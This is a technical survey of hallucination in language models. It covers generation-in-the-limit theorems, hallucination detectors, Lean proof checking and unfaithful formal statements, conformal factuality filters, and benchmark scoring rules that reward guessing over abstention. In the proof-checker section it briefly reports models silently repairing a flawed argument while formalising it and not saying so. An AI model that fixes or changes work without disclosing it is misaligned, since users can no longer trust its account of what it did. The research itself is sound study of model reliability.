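Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem covers the set of true statements only if that set is on a countable list of candidates. If each candidate is a set that some computer program can recognise, the list is countable, because there are only countably many programs. For arbitrary facts, there can be uncountably many candidates. For example, suppose each candidate assigns one birthday to each of infinitely many people. The adversary can leave a person's birthday open while the algorithm guesses, then reveal a date that the algorithm has not tried. The algorithm might therefore never produce a correct new birthday.

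Outputs must be new strings, but they need not state new facts. If the target includes every true sentence about the schoolteacher, an algorithm that has seen "Her birthday is 23 October" could keep producing valid outputs forever by rewording that sentence.

The basic game also doesn't require the output to answer a question. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their theorem to prompts that have arbitrarily long continuations in every candidate language, where the output must begin with the prompt and belong to the target language. The algorithm could still complete "The teacher's birthday is" with "a date that few people know", which may be true but doesn't give the date.

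The guarantee also puts no bound on when the errors must stop. An algorithm that stops making errors only after its trillionth still generates in the limit, so no finite test can confirm or refute the property. Since the algorithm cannot detect when its errors have stopped, it cannot determine when it would be safe to end training.

For a finite list of candidates, Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that the number of examples always enough for generation is one more than the size of the largest finite overlap among any of the candidates. If two candidates share exactly 1,000 strings, 1,001 different examples must rule one of them out. If the overlap is infinite, the algorithm can generate from it without any examples. However, no fixed number of examples is enough to identify the target if one candidate contains all strings and the other contains only those of even length, because a string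 of odd length may appear arbitrarily late.

Charikar and Pabbaraju prove a weaker bound for infinite lists, which depends on the target but not on the order of the examples. For the sets of multiples, n different examples are enough if the target is the nth candidate. The bound is far from tight here, since doubling a single example always gives another member. Their algorithm must also be able to determine whether the overlap between candidates is finite or infinite. They prove that no algorithm that can only test individual strings for membership achieves such a bound for every collection, even if there are only two candidates.

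Kalavasis and colleagues show that when the examples are random instead of adversarial, the probability of getting a generator that could produce a false or repeated string falls exponentially with the number of examples. The constants in this result depend on the target language and how often its strings occur, so a developer who does not know these cannot calculate how many examples are enough.

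## Detectors, proof checkers and statistical filters applied after generation

An algorithm that generates in the limit cannot determine when its errors have stopped. Another approach is to try to catch a model's errors before anyone reads them. A program samples a complete answer from the model, and a checker accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the program can sample again or abstain. Rejection sampling from a grammar works this way, but unlike a grammar checker, which is never wrong about its rule, a checker that judges truth can make mistakes.

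### Coverage and errors in generate-and-check

Suppose that 60% of a model's drafts are true, and the checker accepts 90% of the true drafts and 5% of the false ones. The program generates one draft per question and abstains if the checker rejects it.

| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Accepted | 54% | 2% | 56% |
| Rejected | 6% | 38% | 44% |

The system answers 56% of the questions, and about 3.6% of those answers (2/56) are false. Without the checker, 40% would be false. The drawback is that the system abstains on the other 44% of questions, including 6% of all questions for which the model had drafted a true answer.

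In general, if a share p of the drafts is true and the checker accepts a share *a* of the true drafts and *b* of the false ones, then

false share of answers = (1 − p)*b* / (p*a* + (1 − p)*b*)

The share of false answers depends on the questions as well as the checker. If the questions are so hard that only 10% of drafts are true, the same checker accepts true drafts for 9% of the questions and false drafts for 4.5%, so a third of the accepted answers are false.

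Drawing again after a rejection raises coverage, but it can also raise the share of answers that are false. Suppose the model knows the answers to 60% of the questions and makes a new false guess on each draw for the rest, and the checker accepts 5% of false guesses. For each question the model can't answer, the chance that the checker accepts at least one false guess in 20 draws is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The system then answers about 86% of the questions, and 30% of its answers are false.

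Real checkers can be much weaker than the one in this example. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) used a model's own confidence to decide whether it should answer. The model lists the information that a question requires, rates its confidence in each item from 0 to 1, and answers only if the average is at least 0.9. Şenol tested eleven models on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. On average, the models answered 87.6% of the questions and gave wrong answers to 8.9%, down from 13.1% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

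About 69% of the abstentions were on questions the models would otherwise have answered correctly. The confidence test accepted about 90% of the correct answers, but also about 70% of the wrong ones. The threshold of 0.9 did not guarantee a bound on the error rate, because the confidence ratings are not calibrated probabilities.

### What a detector can learn from true examples

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi and colleagues study when a reliable detector can exist. They adapt Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game by letting the detector also check whether the model could ever produce a given string. After each example, the detector must classify the model as hallucinating or not, where a model hallucinates if it can produce any string outside the target. The detector succeeds if its answers are correct from some step on.

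Their theorem is that a detector exists for a countable collection of languages if and only if some algorithm can identify the target, which Gold and Angluin showed to be impossible for most collections. The proof converts each kind of algorithm into the other:

- **From identification to detection:** An algorithm that identifies the target eventually settles on the right language. The detector can then go through all possible strings and look for one that the model produces and the language lacks.
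- **From detection to identification:** An algorithm runs the detector on each candidate language as if that language were a model. The examples eventually rule out any candidate that lacks part of the target, and the detector eventually flags any candidate that contains something outside it. The first candidate to pass both tests is then the target.

The half-lines discussed above show why true examples are not enough. Suppose a model can produce any integer. The adversary can reuse its strategy against identification, presenting examples from one half-line until the detector reports that the model hallucinates, then moving to a longer one. The detector must eventually report this each time, because the current half-line could be the target. The target turns out to be the set of all integers, so the model never hallucinated, but the detector reported that it did infinitely often.

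Karbasi and colleagues also say that no detector exists for the sets of multiples, but this appears to be a mistake. The greatest common divisor of the examples eventually identifies the target, so by their theorem a detector exists.

Detection becomes possible for every countable collection when the detector is also shown labelled errors. In this setting, the adversary goes through every possible string and labels each one true or false. The detector checks whether the model could produce any of the strings labelled false so far. If the model can produce a false string, that string eventually appears, and the detector correctly reports hallucination from then on. If the model can't produce any false strings, the detector never reports hallucination.

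Like Kalavasis and colleagues, Karbasi and colleagues see this as support for training on human feedback. But the detector in the proof recognises only errors that someone has already labelled, and it evaluates a whole model instead of a single answer. It could not reject "15-06" as the schoolteacher's birthday until someone had labelled that statement as false. The theorem also gives no upper bound on the number of labels needed, and it assumes that all of them are correct.

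### Proof checkers

In mathematics, a checker does not need labels, because a program can verify a proof. In Lean, a programming language widely used for this purpose, the user writes a statement and its proof, and a small program called the kernel verifies that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Users mark gaps in a proof with the word "sorry", and a proof with a gap does not count as complete.

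The kernel never accepts a false proof unless it has a bug, so *b* in the formula above is zero. A program can then draw thousands of proofs without raising the share of false theorems among those it accepts. Checks in ordinary language are less dependable. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project that used AI to screen 700 conjectures, listed as open on a website of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, before experts evaluated the results. According to *LeanMarathon* (2026), only 6.5% of 200 graded candidate solutions from this project were "meaningfully correct".

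The main drawback of accepting only machine-checked proofs is that many problems go unanswered. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested five AI systems on 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026 and counted only solutions in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem. Feedback from the checker helps on easier problems. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a large collection of Lean statements maintained by Google DeepMind, reports results on 100 statements, half of them solved research problems and most of the others simpler. Claude Opus 5 proved 39% of them in a single attempt and 68% when it could use Lean to test and revise its work. Because of the computability limit, a system that always stops cannot prove every provable statement in general, however much feedback it gets.

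### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Lean's guarantee covers the formal statement. Whether that statement expresses the question someone asked is a matter of translation, which the kernel cannot check.

In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI prover made by the company Harmonic, proved a Lean version of Erdős Problem 124. Nguyễn (2025) opened the thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* on a forum for Lean users, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard soon asked there for someone to confirm that the formal statement was right. The proof was sound, but the problem was easier than Erdős had presumably intended. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, so the problem as stated followed from a known result.

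Erdős Problem 728 shows how much a missing condition can matter. It concerns whole numbers *a*, *b* and n for which *a*! × *b*! divides n! × (*a* + *b* − n)!, where *a*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *a*. An early Lean version asked whether, for all positive constants ε and C, such numbers exist with *a* and *b* both greater than εn and

*a* + *b* > n + C log n

The uncorrected statement of Erdős Problem #728 has a trivial solution. If n = 1, log n is zero, and *a* and *b* can be any consecutive numbers greater than ε. For example, 2! × 3! = 12 divides 1! × 4! = 24. Lean would accept such a proof, although it avoids the real difficulty. *Formal Conjectures* traces the error to the original wording of the problem. The corrected version adds an upper limit on *a* + *b*, which rules out n = 1. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) credits Aristotle with a formal proof in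 January 2026 and describes the problem as fully resolved.

In other cases the source is correct and the translation is wrong. One definition in the same collection required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd. Lean treats a polynomial as having infinitely many coefficients, all zero beyond its highest power, and zero is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any claim about all such polynomials was automatically true. The maintainers have fixed 291 unfaithful statements in the collection, which now has 7,559. An audit of the 100 statements used in the test above found 14 unfaithful ones. Seven had changed only slightly in meaning, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. Only those three could give a prover credit for a result it had not proved.

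AI translators make similar mistakes. *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes a system that translates published group theory into Lean. Its translation of one theorem assumed the theorem's own conclusion, so the proof was trivial and Lean accepted it. The error was discovered only when the system needed the theorem for a later result and could not use it. A user who wanted only that theorem might never have noticed.

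One safeguard is to settle the formal statement before anyone attempts a proof. In 2026, OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time under an external force. It used, with only technical changes, a Lean statement that was already public in the *Formal Conjectures* collection before the proof existed.

This protects the final theorem, but Lean doesn't verify an accompanying written proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code. For one lemma, the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the closest Lean result requires five. The Lean result is weaker and has a different proof, so it does not confirm the paper's lemma. Bastounis and colleagues do not dispute the final theorem or claim that the paper's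 lemma is wrong.

A model can correct errors in an argument while translating it into Lean, so Lean's acceptance of the translation does not show that the original argument was valid. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a false argument for the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The argument used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of the correct (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model corrected the error without saying so and returned a valid proof. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) reports that this also happened in real research. Aristotle formalised a proof drafted by ChatGPT and repaired a gap in it, which the researchers noticed only afterwards.

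### Conformal factuality

Most factual statements have no formal proof. For these, a program can filter the model's claims and offer a statistical guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted a technique called conformal prediction, which uses labelled data to choose a threshold with a known failure rate. Their method amounts to these steps:

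1. Have the model answer n sample questions, and split each answer into separate claims.
2. Give each claim a confidence score. One option is to draw five more answers to the same question and count how many contain the claim.
3. Have people label each claim true or false.
4. For each answer, record the highest score of any false claim. If there are no false claims, record the lowest possible score.
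5. Sort the n recorded scores from lowest to highest. Choose a permitted failure rate α, round (n + 1)(1 − α) up to a whole number k, and use the kth score as the threshold.
6. For each new answer, remove every claim with a score at or below the threshold and merge the rest into a text.

Suppose nine sample questions have recorded scores of 0, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.55, 0.63 and 0.80. If α is 0.2, then k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 0.63. A model then writes that the schoolteacher taught history, a claim that scores 0.90, and that she was born on 15 June, a claim that scores 0.20. The filter keeps only the first claim.

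The method guarantees that

P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

The proof compares the score that the new answer would have if someone labelled it with the recorded scores in the sample. The theorem assumes that the ten questions are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, as with random draws from one source. The new score is then equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. With probability 8/10 it is among the lowest eight, so it is no higher than 0.63 and the filter removes every false claim.

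The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are random, but random scores lead to a high threshold that removes many true claims. It does depend on how claims are labeled. Mohri and Hashimoto count a claim as true if it follows from a chosen reference, such as the relevant Wikipedia pages, so an error in the reference passes through the filter.

### Averages over questions and answers

If an answer consists of a single claim, such as a birthday, removing that claim means abstaining. The filter is then a rule for selective answering with a bound on risk. The bound limits false answers as a share of all questions, including those the system leaves unanswered. In the opening example, the system gives false answers to 2% of all questions, but 3.6% of its answers are false. Under a bound of 2%, a system that answers only 5% of questions could be wrong in 40% of its answers.

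The guarantee also averages over topics. Suppose four-fifths of the questions concern famous people and the rest concern obscure ones. A filter could meet an 80% target by removing every false claim from 95% of the answers about famous people but only 20% of those about obscure ones (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.80). Someone who asks about the schoolteacher would then get far less protection than the target suggests. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a later method, by Cherian and colleagues, that extends the guarantee to chosen subgroups of questions.

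Mohri and Hashimoto tested their filter on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets. The share of answers without a false claim rose from about 30% to 80% for short biographies, from 78% to 93% for questions people had typed into Google, and from 75% to 95% for mathematics problems. The filter removed about half of the claims in the biographies. A gain of about 15 percentage points required removing about a quarter of the claims for the Google questions and about a tenth for the mathematics problems. The guarantee is also an average over samples of labelled questions. In repeated random splits of such small datasets, the share of answers without a false claim varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

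### Emptied answers and shifted data

If the filter removes everything from an answer, the empty answer counts as a success because it contains no false claim. Suppose the filter empties 40% of the answers and two-thirds of the rest are entirely true. The success rate is 0.40 + 0.60 × 2/3 = 80%, but a third of the non-empty answers contain an error.

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the filter on biographies, mathematics problems and search questions. They always gave the model a document with the relevant information, so an empty answer was a failure of the system. They measured the share of answers that kept at least one claim, the share of those that were entirely true, and whether an answer still contained enough correct information to resolve the question. At high factuality targets, the filter often left little or nothing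 of use.

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when the questions are not exchangeable. When they set the threshold using labelled claims from GPT-4 and applied it to answers from the much smaller Qwen3-4B, the share of fully true answers could fall below the target, especially on mathematics. Some scoring methods still met the target, but only by removing many more true claims, and they did not meet it consistently with other models. A developer who updates a model may therefore need new labels before the guarantee applies again.

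In another test, the researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the answers with plausible falsehoods written by a model. The share of fully true answers fell sharply. Adding enough such falsehoods to the labelled data raised the filter's threshold and brought the share back to the target, but the filter then removed every claim from many more answers. A developer would also have to know roughly how common such falsehoods will be. With 25% of true claims replaced in the test answers and only 10% in the labelled data, the share of fully true answers stayed far below the target.

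Better scores can reduce the loss of true claims, and they don't require a large model. A small model trained to judge whether a document supports a sentence matched or outperformed large language models at scoring, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

For claims about images, *IntroConformal* (2026) instead bounds the average share of unsupported claims among those that remain after filtering. An answer with one error in ten claims therefore counts as a small failure instead of a complete one, though an empty answer still has a risk of zero.

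Filtering claims one by one can also break an argument, because the remaining steps may depend on one that the filter removed. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this by representing the claims as a dependency graph and keeping a step only if the steps it depends on also remain. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that the method's guarantee assumes the true dependencies are known, but in practice they may not be.

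A filter can only delete, so it cannot supply an answer that the draft lacked. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) instead samples from the model's distribution conditioned on answers with high claim scores, much as exact conditioning on a grammar does. The resulting answers were more useful than filtered ones at the same target, especially when claims depended on each other. As with grammars, the correction to the model's distribution is hard to estimate when the model gives acceptable answers very little probability.

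Some conformal methods return several answers and guarantee only that at least one is correct. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that samples answers until a calibrated stopping rule indicates that the set probably includes an acceptable one. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) aims for the same kind of guarantee. Such a guarantee is useful to someone who can recognise the right answer. For the schoolteacher's birthday, a list of all 366 possible dates would satisfy it, even though 365 of them are false.

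## Scoring rules that reward guessing or abstention

A filter that replaces doubtful answers with abstentions makes a system more reliable but can lower its test score, because many tests give an abstention the same zero as a wrong answer. In their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that this helps explain why hallucination persists although many methods reduce it. Developers choose data, algorithms and models partly by their test scores, so a method that lowers scores is less likely to reach users. This argument doesn't depend on the paper's error theorems, which concern pretraining.

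### Why guessing wins under right-or-wrong grading

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model has a finite list of m possible answers, and pᵢ is the probability, by the model's own estimate, that answer i is correct. If the list always contains a correct answer, then

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ ≥ 1

Suppose a question has m possible answers, at least one of which is correct, and a model scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. The answers' probabilities of being correct sum to at least 1, and the sum can exceed 1 because several answers may be correct. The largest probability is therefore at least 1/m. An answer's expected score equals its probability of being correct, so the best guess has an expected score of at least 1/m. Abstaining therefore never maximises the expected score, however uncertain the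 model is.

A model that has no information about the schoolteacher's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average by guessing. On 10,000 such questions, a model that always guesses would score about 27 points and state about 9,973 false birthdays, while a model that always abstains would score zero.

The proof does not depend on how the model works. Kalai and colleagues point out that it also applies to systems with a search engine, which still gain by guessing whenever the search fails. The one exception is a question with no correct answer, where a guess and an abstention both score zero.

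### What the leading tests reward

Kalai and colleagues checked how ten prominent tests, taken from four leaderboards, score abstentions. Nine give them no credit. These include the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the mathematics tests MATH and Omni-MATH, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of fields. On SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real software, reporting that no repair was found scores the same as submitting a broken one.

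The exception is WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users from 1 to 10. Even there, an abstention may score lower than a hallucination, because the instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors.

Several of the ten tests also use language models as graders, which sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct. These errors raise a guess's expected score above its probability of being correct.

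The survey is small, dates from June 2025, and covers the tests that attract the most attention. Some other tests do reward abstention. One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing the scene of a bombing and asks which of them probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell from the text.

### The threshold for answering

A penalty for errors changes the incentive. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs L points. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is

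p − (1 − p)L = p(1 + L) − L

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, exactly when

p > L/(1 + L)

The table gives this threshold for four penalties, along with the expected score of an answer that is 60% likely to be correct and of a blind guess at a birthday.

| Penalty L | Answer if p is above | Expected score at p = 60% | Expected score of a birthday guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.003 |
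| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | −0.99 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | −2.99 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −8.97 |

The same rule can take other forms. Instead of penalizing errors, a test can award t = L/(1 + L) points for abstaining, which is 0.75 when L = 3. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) awards 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for an error and 0 for an abstention. At t = 0.85, a correct answer scores 0.15 and an error scores −0.85. All three forms have the same threshold but different scales, so their average scores cannot be compared directly.

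If a model answers a share c of questions correctly and a share w incorrectly, its average score is c − Lw, where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. This score is positive only if more than L/(1 + L) of the answers it gives are correct, which is 75% when L = 3. A model that always abstains scores zero whatever the penalty.

Some exams have long penalized wrong answers and told students the penalty in advance. Kalai and colleagues mention India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT.

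### Open rubrics

Tests that penalise language models for errors have usually done so without telling the model about the penalty. Kalai and colleagues call this a closed rubric, and they propose open rubrics, which state the scoring rule with each question.

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use, since a made-up weight limit for a lift does more harm than a made-up expansion of an acronym. If a test doesn't state its penalty, a model can't reliably match its caution to it, and a model that suits one penalty will generally do worse under another. If the test states the penalty, a single model can do well under different penalties by adjusting how often it abstains.

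In their experiments, Kalai and colleagues told the model how much credit an abstention would earn and instructed it to abstain if its probability of being correct was below the threshold. For scoring by ordinary accuracy, the instruction began, "Never abstain. Make your best guess if unsure."

They also repeated the SimpleQA comparison of GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini, with and without an instruction to guess.

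| Model and condition | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When both had to guess, GPT-5-mini scored higher. It answered an extra 61.7% of the questions, but its share of correct answers rose by only 5.8 percentage points. About 9% of the extra answers were therefore right, which suggests that it had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong. Even without a stated rule, a penalty of 0.09 points per error would have given GPT-5-mini the higher score.

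### The SimpleQA experiment

The main experiment tested whether a scoring rule would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. (*Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to the published code, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.)

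The method is a consistency check:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model reads both answers and judges whether they agree.
3. If they agree, the system returns the first answer. Otherwise it replies "I don't know".

The researchers scored each model with and without the check, and with and without a stated rule. Each cell in the table shows the average score without the check, then with it.

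| Model | No rule stated, L = 0 | No rule stated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

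All sixteen differences are statistically significant. The first column of scores is ordinary accuracy, which the check lowers for every model. The difference between the first two columns is the error rate. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check reduced the error rate from 28% to 9% and accuracy from 71% to 61%. It removed nearly two errors for each correct answer lost, but accuracy doesn't measure the reduction in errors.

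When the scoring rule is stated, the check raises every score in the table. Kalai and colleagues report the same result at L = 3 and L = 9, and they conclude that open rubrics consistently encourage developers to adopt the check.

Part of this result comes from the penalty alone. At L = 1, the check already improves every score when the model has no information about the rule. At L = 0, however, abstaining is pointless, so the researchers replaced the consistency check with a prompt that asks the model to pick the better of its two answers. Gemini 3 Pro's rise from 0.71 to 0.73 at this setting therefore comes from having a second attempt.

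Stating the rule, even without any check, raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 at L = 1. At L = 0, it raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 0.37 to 0.46, because the model had been abstaining on many questions that it could sometimes answer correctly.

Kalai and colleagues also found that, in all cases but one, the models abstained more when the stated threshold was higher, though still not enough. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. When they were instructed to abstain below 75% confidence, less than 75% of the answers they gave were right.

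A penalty for wrong answers gives a model a reason to abstain, but the model also needs a good estimate of its chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes this about its own scoring rule. A model may also abstain more often just because the prompt mentions abstaining, whatever the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) is designed to separate these effects in open models. It compares numerical thresholds, including different wordings of the same threshold, with a plain request to say "I don't know" when unsure of the answer. It also corrects a misprint in the 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues, which gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%. The correct penalty is 3, since a penalty of 2 gives a threshold of about 67%.

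Kalai and colleagues call their experiment stylised. They used each model's default settings and did not adjust for cost, so the results are not a fair ranking of the four models. They also did not train any models. The experiment shows that one method would gain points under a different rule, but no one has yet tested whether developers would produce more reliable models if leaderboards adopted that rule.

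### Objections to open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues accept that closed rubrics are closer to real use, because people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could follow stated thresholds perfectly and still guess freely in ordinary conversation. They suggest that a closed rubric with penalties suited to each question could test whether a model recognises how serious an error would be, but someone would first have to quantify each harm.

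*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests commercial systems that answer from retrieved documents. It deducts 4 points for each error, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 80%. It does not tell the systems this rule, because the aim is to measure how often they abstain as sold rather than how well they follow scoring instructions.

Three categories are also too few to describe many useful replies. "I would guess 23 October, but I'm not sure" is neither a plain answer nor an abstention, and neither is "In the autumn", which may be all the person needs. A strict grader would count a biography with one wrong detail as an error, just like one that is wrong throughout. Kalai and colleagues list hedging, omitting doubtful details and asking a question in return as other ways to express uncertainty, but they defend the three categories as an improvement on two.

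Another option is to ask for a confidence figure with every answer, as Humanity's Last Exam does, and measure how well the figures match the model's accuracy. Kalai and colleagues argue that this kind of calibration does not measure hallucination. A model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated, while a model that is always right but always reports 0% confidence has the worst possible calibration.

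Penalties can also favour a useless system, since a model that always abstains outscores any model with a negative total. A test can expose this by also reporting accuracy or a score at L = 0, where constant abstention earns nothing. Tests can also check for the opposite fault of answering when no answer is right. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removes the correct option from multiple-choice questions and offers 4 points for a correct answer, with a penalty of 0.5, 1 or 2 for a wrong one. Every remaining option is wrong, so only abstaining avoids a penalty.

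### Scores in late 2026

SimpleQA was built to reward abstention. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, describes the ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as possible and doesn't attempt those it isn't confident about. Its graders therefore separate wrong answers from questions not attempted. But Kalai and colleagues note that companies often report only accuracy on SimpleQA.

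AA-Omniscience, a newer test by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, puts the penalty in its main score. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. Models answer from memory, without search or other tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, but it gives no figure for the penalty, so it falls between an open and a closed rubric. A language model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The score is

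100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

This is the rule with L = 1, multiplied by 100. It ranges from −100 to 100, and partial answers and abstentions count as zero.

At the benchmark's launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that always abstained would have scored zero and come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8. It answered 36% of the questions correctly, implying that about 31% of its responses were wrong. GPT-5 was more accurate, at 39%, but it gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it did not get right, which puts its score at about −10. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with 13.

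Scores have risen a great deal since then. In October 2026 the company released version 1.1, with 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version drops questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with the original's, and most models score lower on it. Even so, Claude Fable 5.2 leads *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in early December 2026 with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%.

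The difference between these two figures implies that about 12% of the model's responses were wrong, so about 87% of the answers it gave were right, leaving aside any partial ones. With the same responses, it would still score above zero with a penalty of 3, but not with a penalty of 9, which requires more than 90% of answers to be right. It might abstain more often if the test stated the higher penalty.

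The company also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. This is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct:

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

This rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give the right answer. The published figures for Claude Fable 5.2 imply a rate of roughly 12/21, or 57%, although only about 12% of all its responses were wrong. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. A model can reach a low rate by abstaining whenever its confidence is low, even if it can answer few questions correctly. Kalai and colleagues note that a small model that has learned no Māori can easily decline a question in that language, while a model that has learned some must estimate whether it has learned enough to answer.

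The rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gives 79 correct answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 abstentions to 100 questions, so its rate is 12/21, or 57%. It then learns the answers to 5 of the questions it abstained on. It still makes 12 errors, but its rate is now 12/16, or 75%, while its net score (correct answers minus wrong ones) rises from 67 to 72.

This affects the Intelligence Index, the company's overall ranking of models, which Artificial Analysis calculates from nine tests. The index leaves out the net score and instead gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to 1 minus the hallucination rate. In the example, these two parts contribute 10.0 points before the improvement and 9.7 after it, so learning five more answers without making any new errors lowers the model's score on the index. Unlike most of the tests in the 2025 survey, the index gives credit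 for abstaining, but at this level of accuracy it can reward abstaining even on questions that the model would get right.

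## Counting inadmissible, false and unsupported outputs separately

A score based on correct answers, errors and abstentions treats all errors alike, although some are much easier to catch than others. Suppose systems A and B get the same 100 questions. Both give 65 correct answers, make 25 errors and abstain on 10, so they get the same score. Of A's errors, 20 are inadmissible, such as "31-02" for a birthday, and 5 are admissible but false. All of B's errors are admissible but false.

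Both systems have an error rate of 25%, so any fixed penalty for errors gives them the same score. But a program that checks the format can replace 20 of A's errors with abstentions and can't catch any of B's.

| System | Correct | False | Inadmissible | Abstained | False share of admissible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, as generated | 65 | 5 | 20 | 10 | 7% |
| A, inadmissible outputs rejected | 65 | 5 | 0 | 30 | 7% |
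| A with a mask, worst case | 65 | 25 | 0 | 10 | 28% |
| B, with or without a format check | 65 | 25 | 0 | 10 | 28% |

With a penalty of one point per error, rejecting inadmissible outputs raises A's score from 40 to 60, while B's stays at 40. Masking is riskier because it can turn inadmissible outputs into false ones. If it makes all 20 inadmissible outputs false and leaves the other replies unchanged, A's results match B's. If it makes all 20 correct, A gets 85 answers right. The error rate before masking does not indicate which will happen.

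### What benchmarks count as a hallucination

Published hallucination rates are hard to compare because benchmarks define hallucination differently. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines it relative to the model's input and training data, whether or not they are true. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the input or lacks support in it, while an extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data. *HalluLens* treats factuality, or agreement with the world, as a separate problem.

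In one of their examples, a model with training data up to September 2023 states that the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo. This has been false since the 2024 Games in Paris, but it matches the training data, so it isn't a hallucination under their definition. In another example, a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games in Cape Town and asks where the document says they were held. The answer "Paris" is true of the real Games, but it is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

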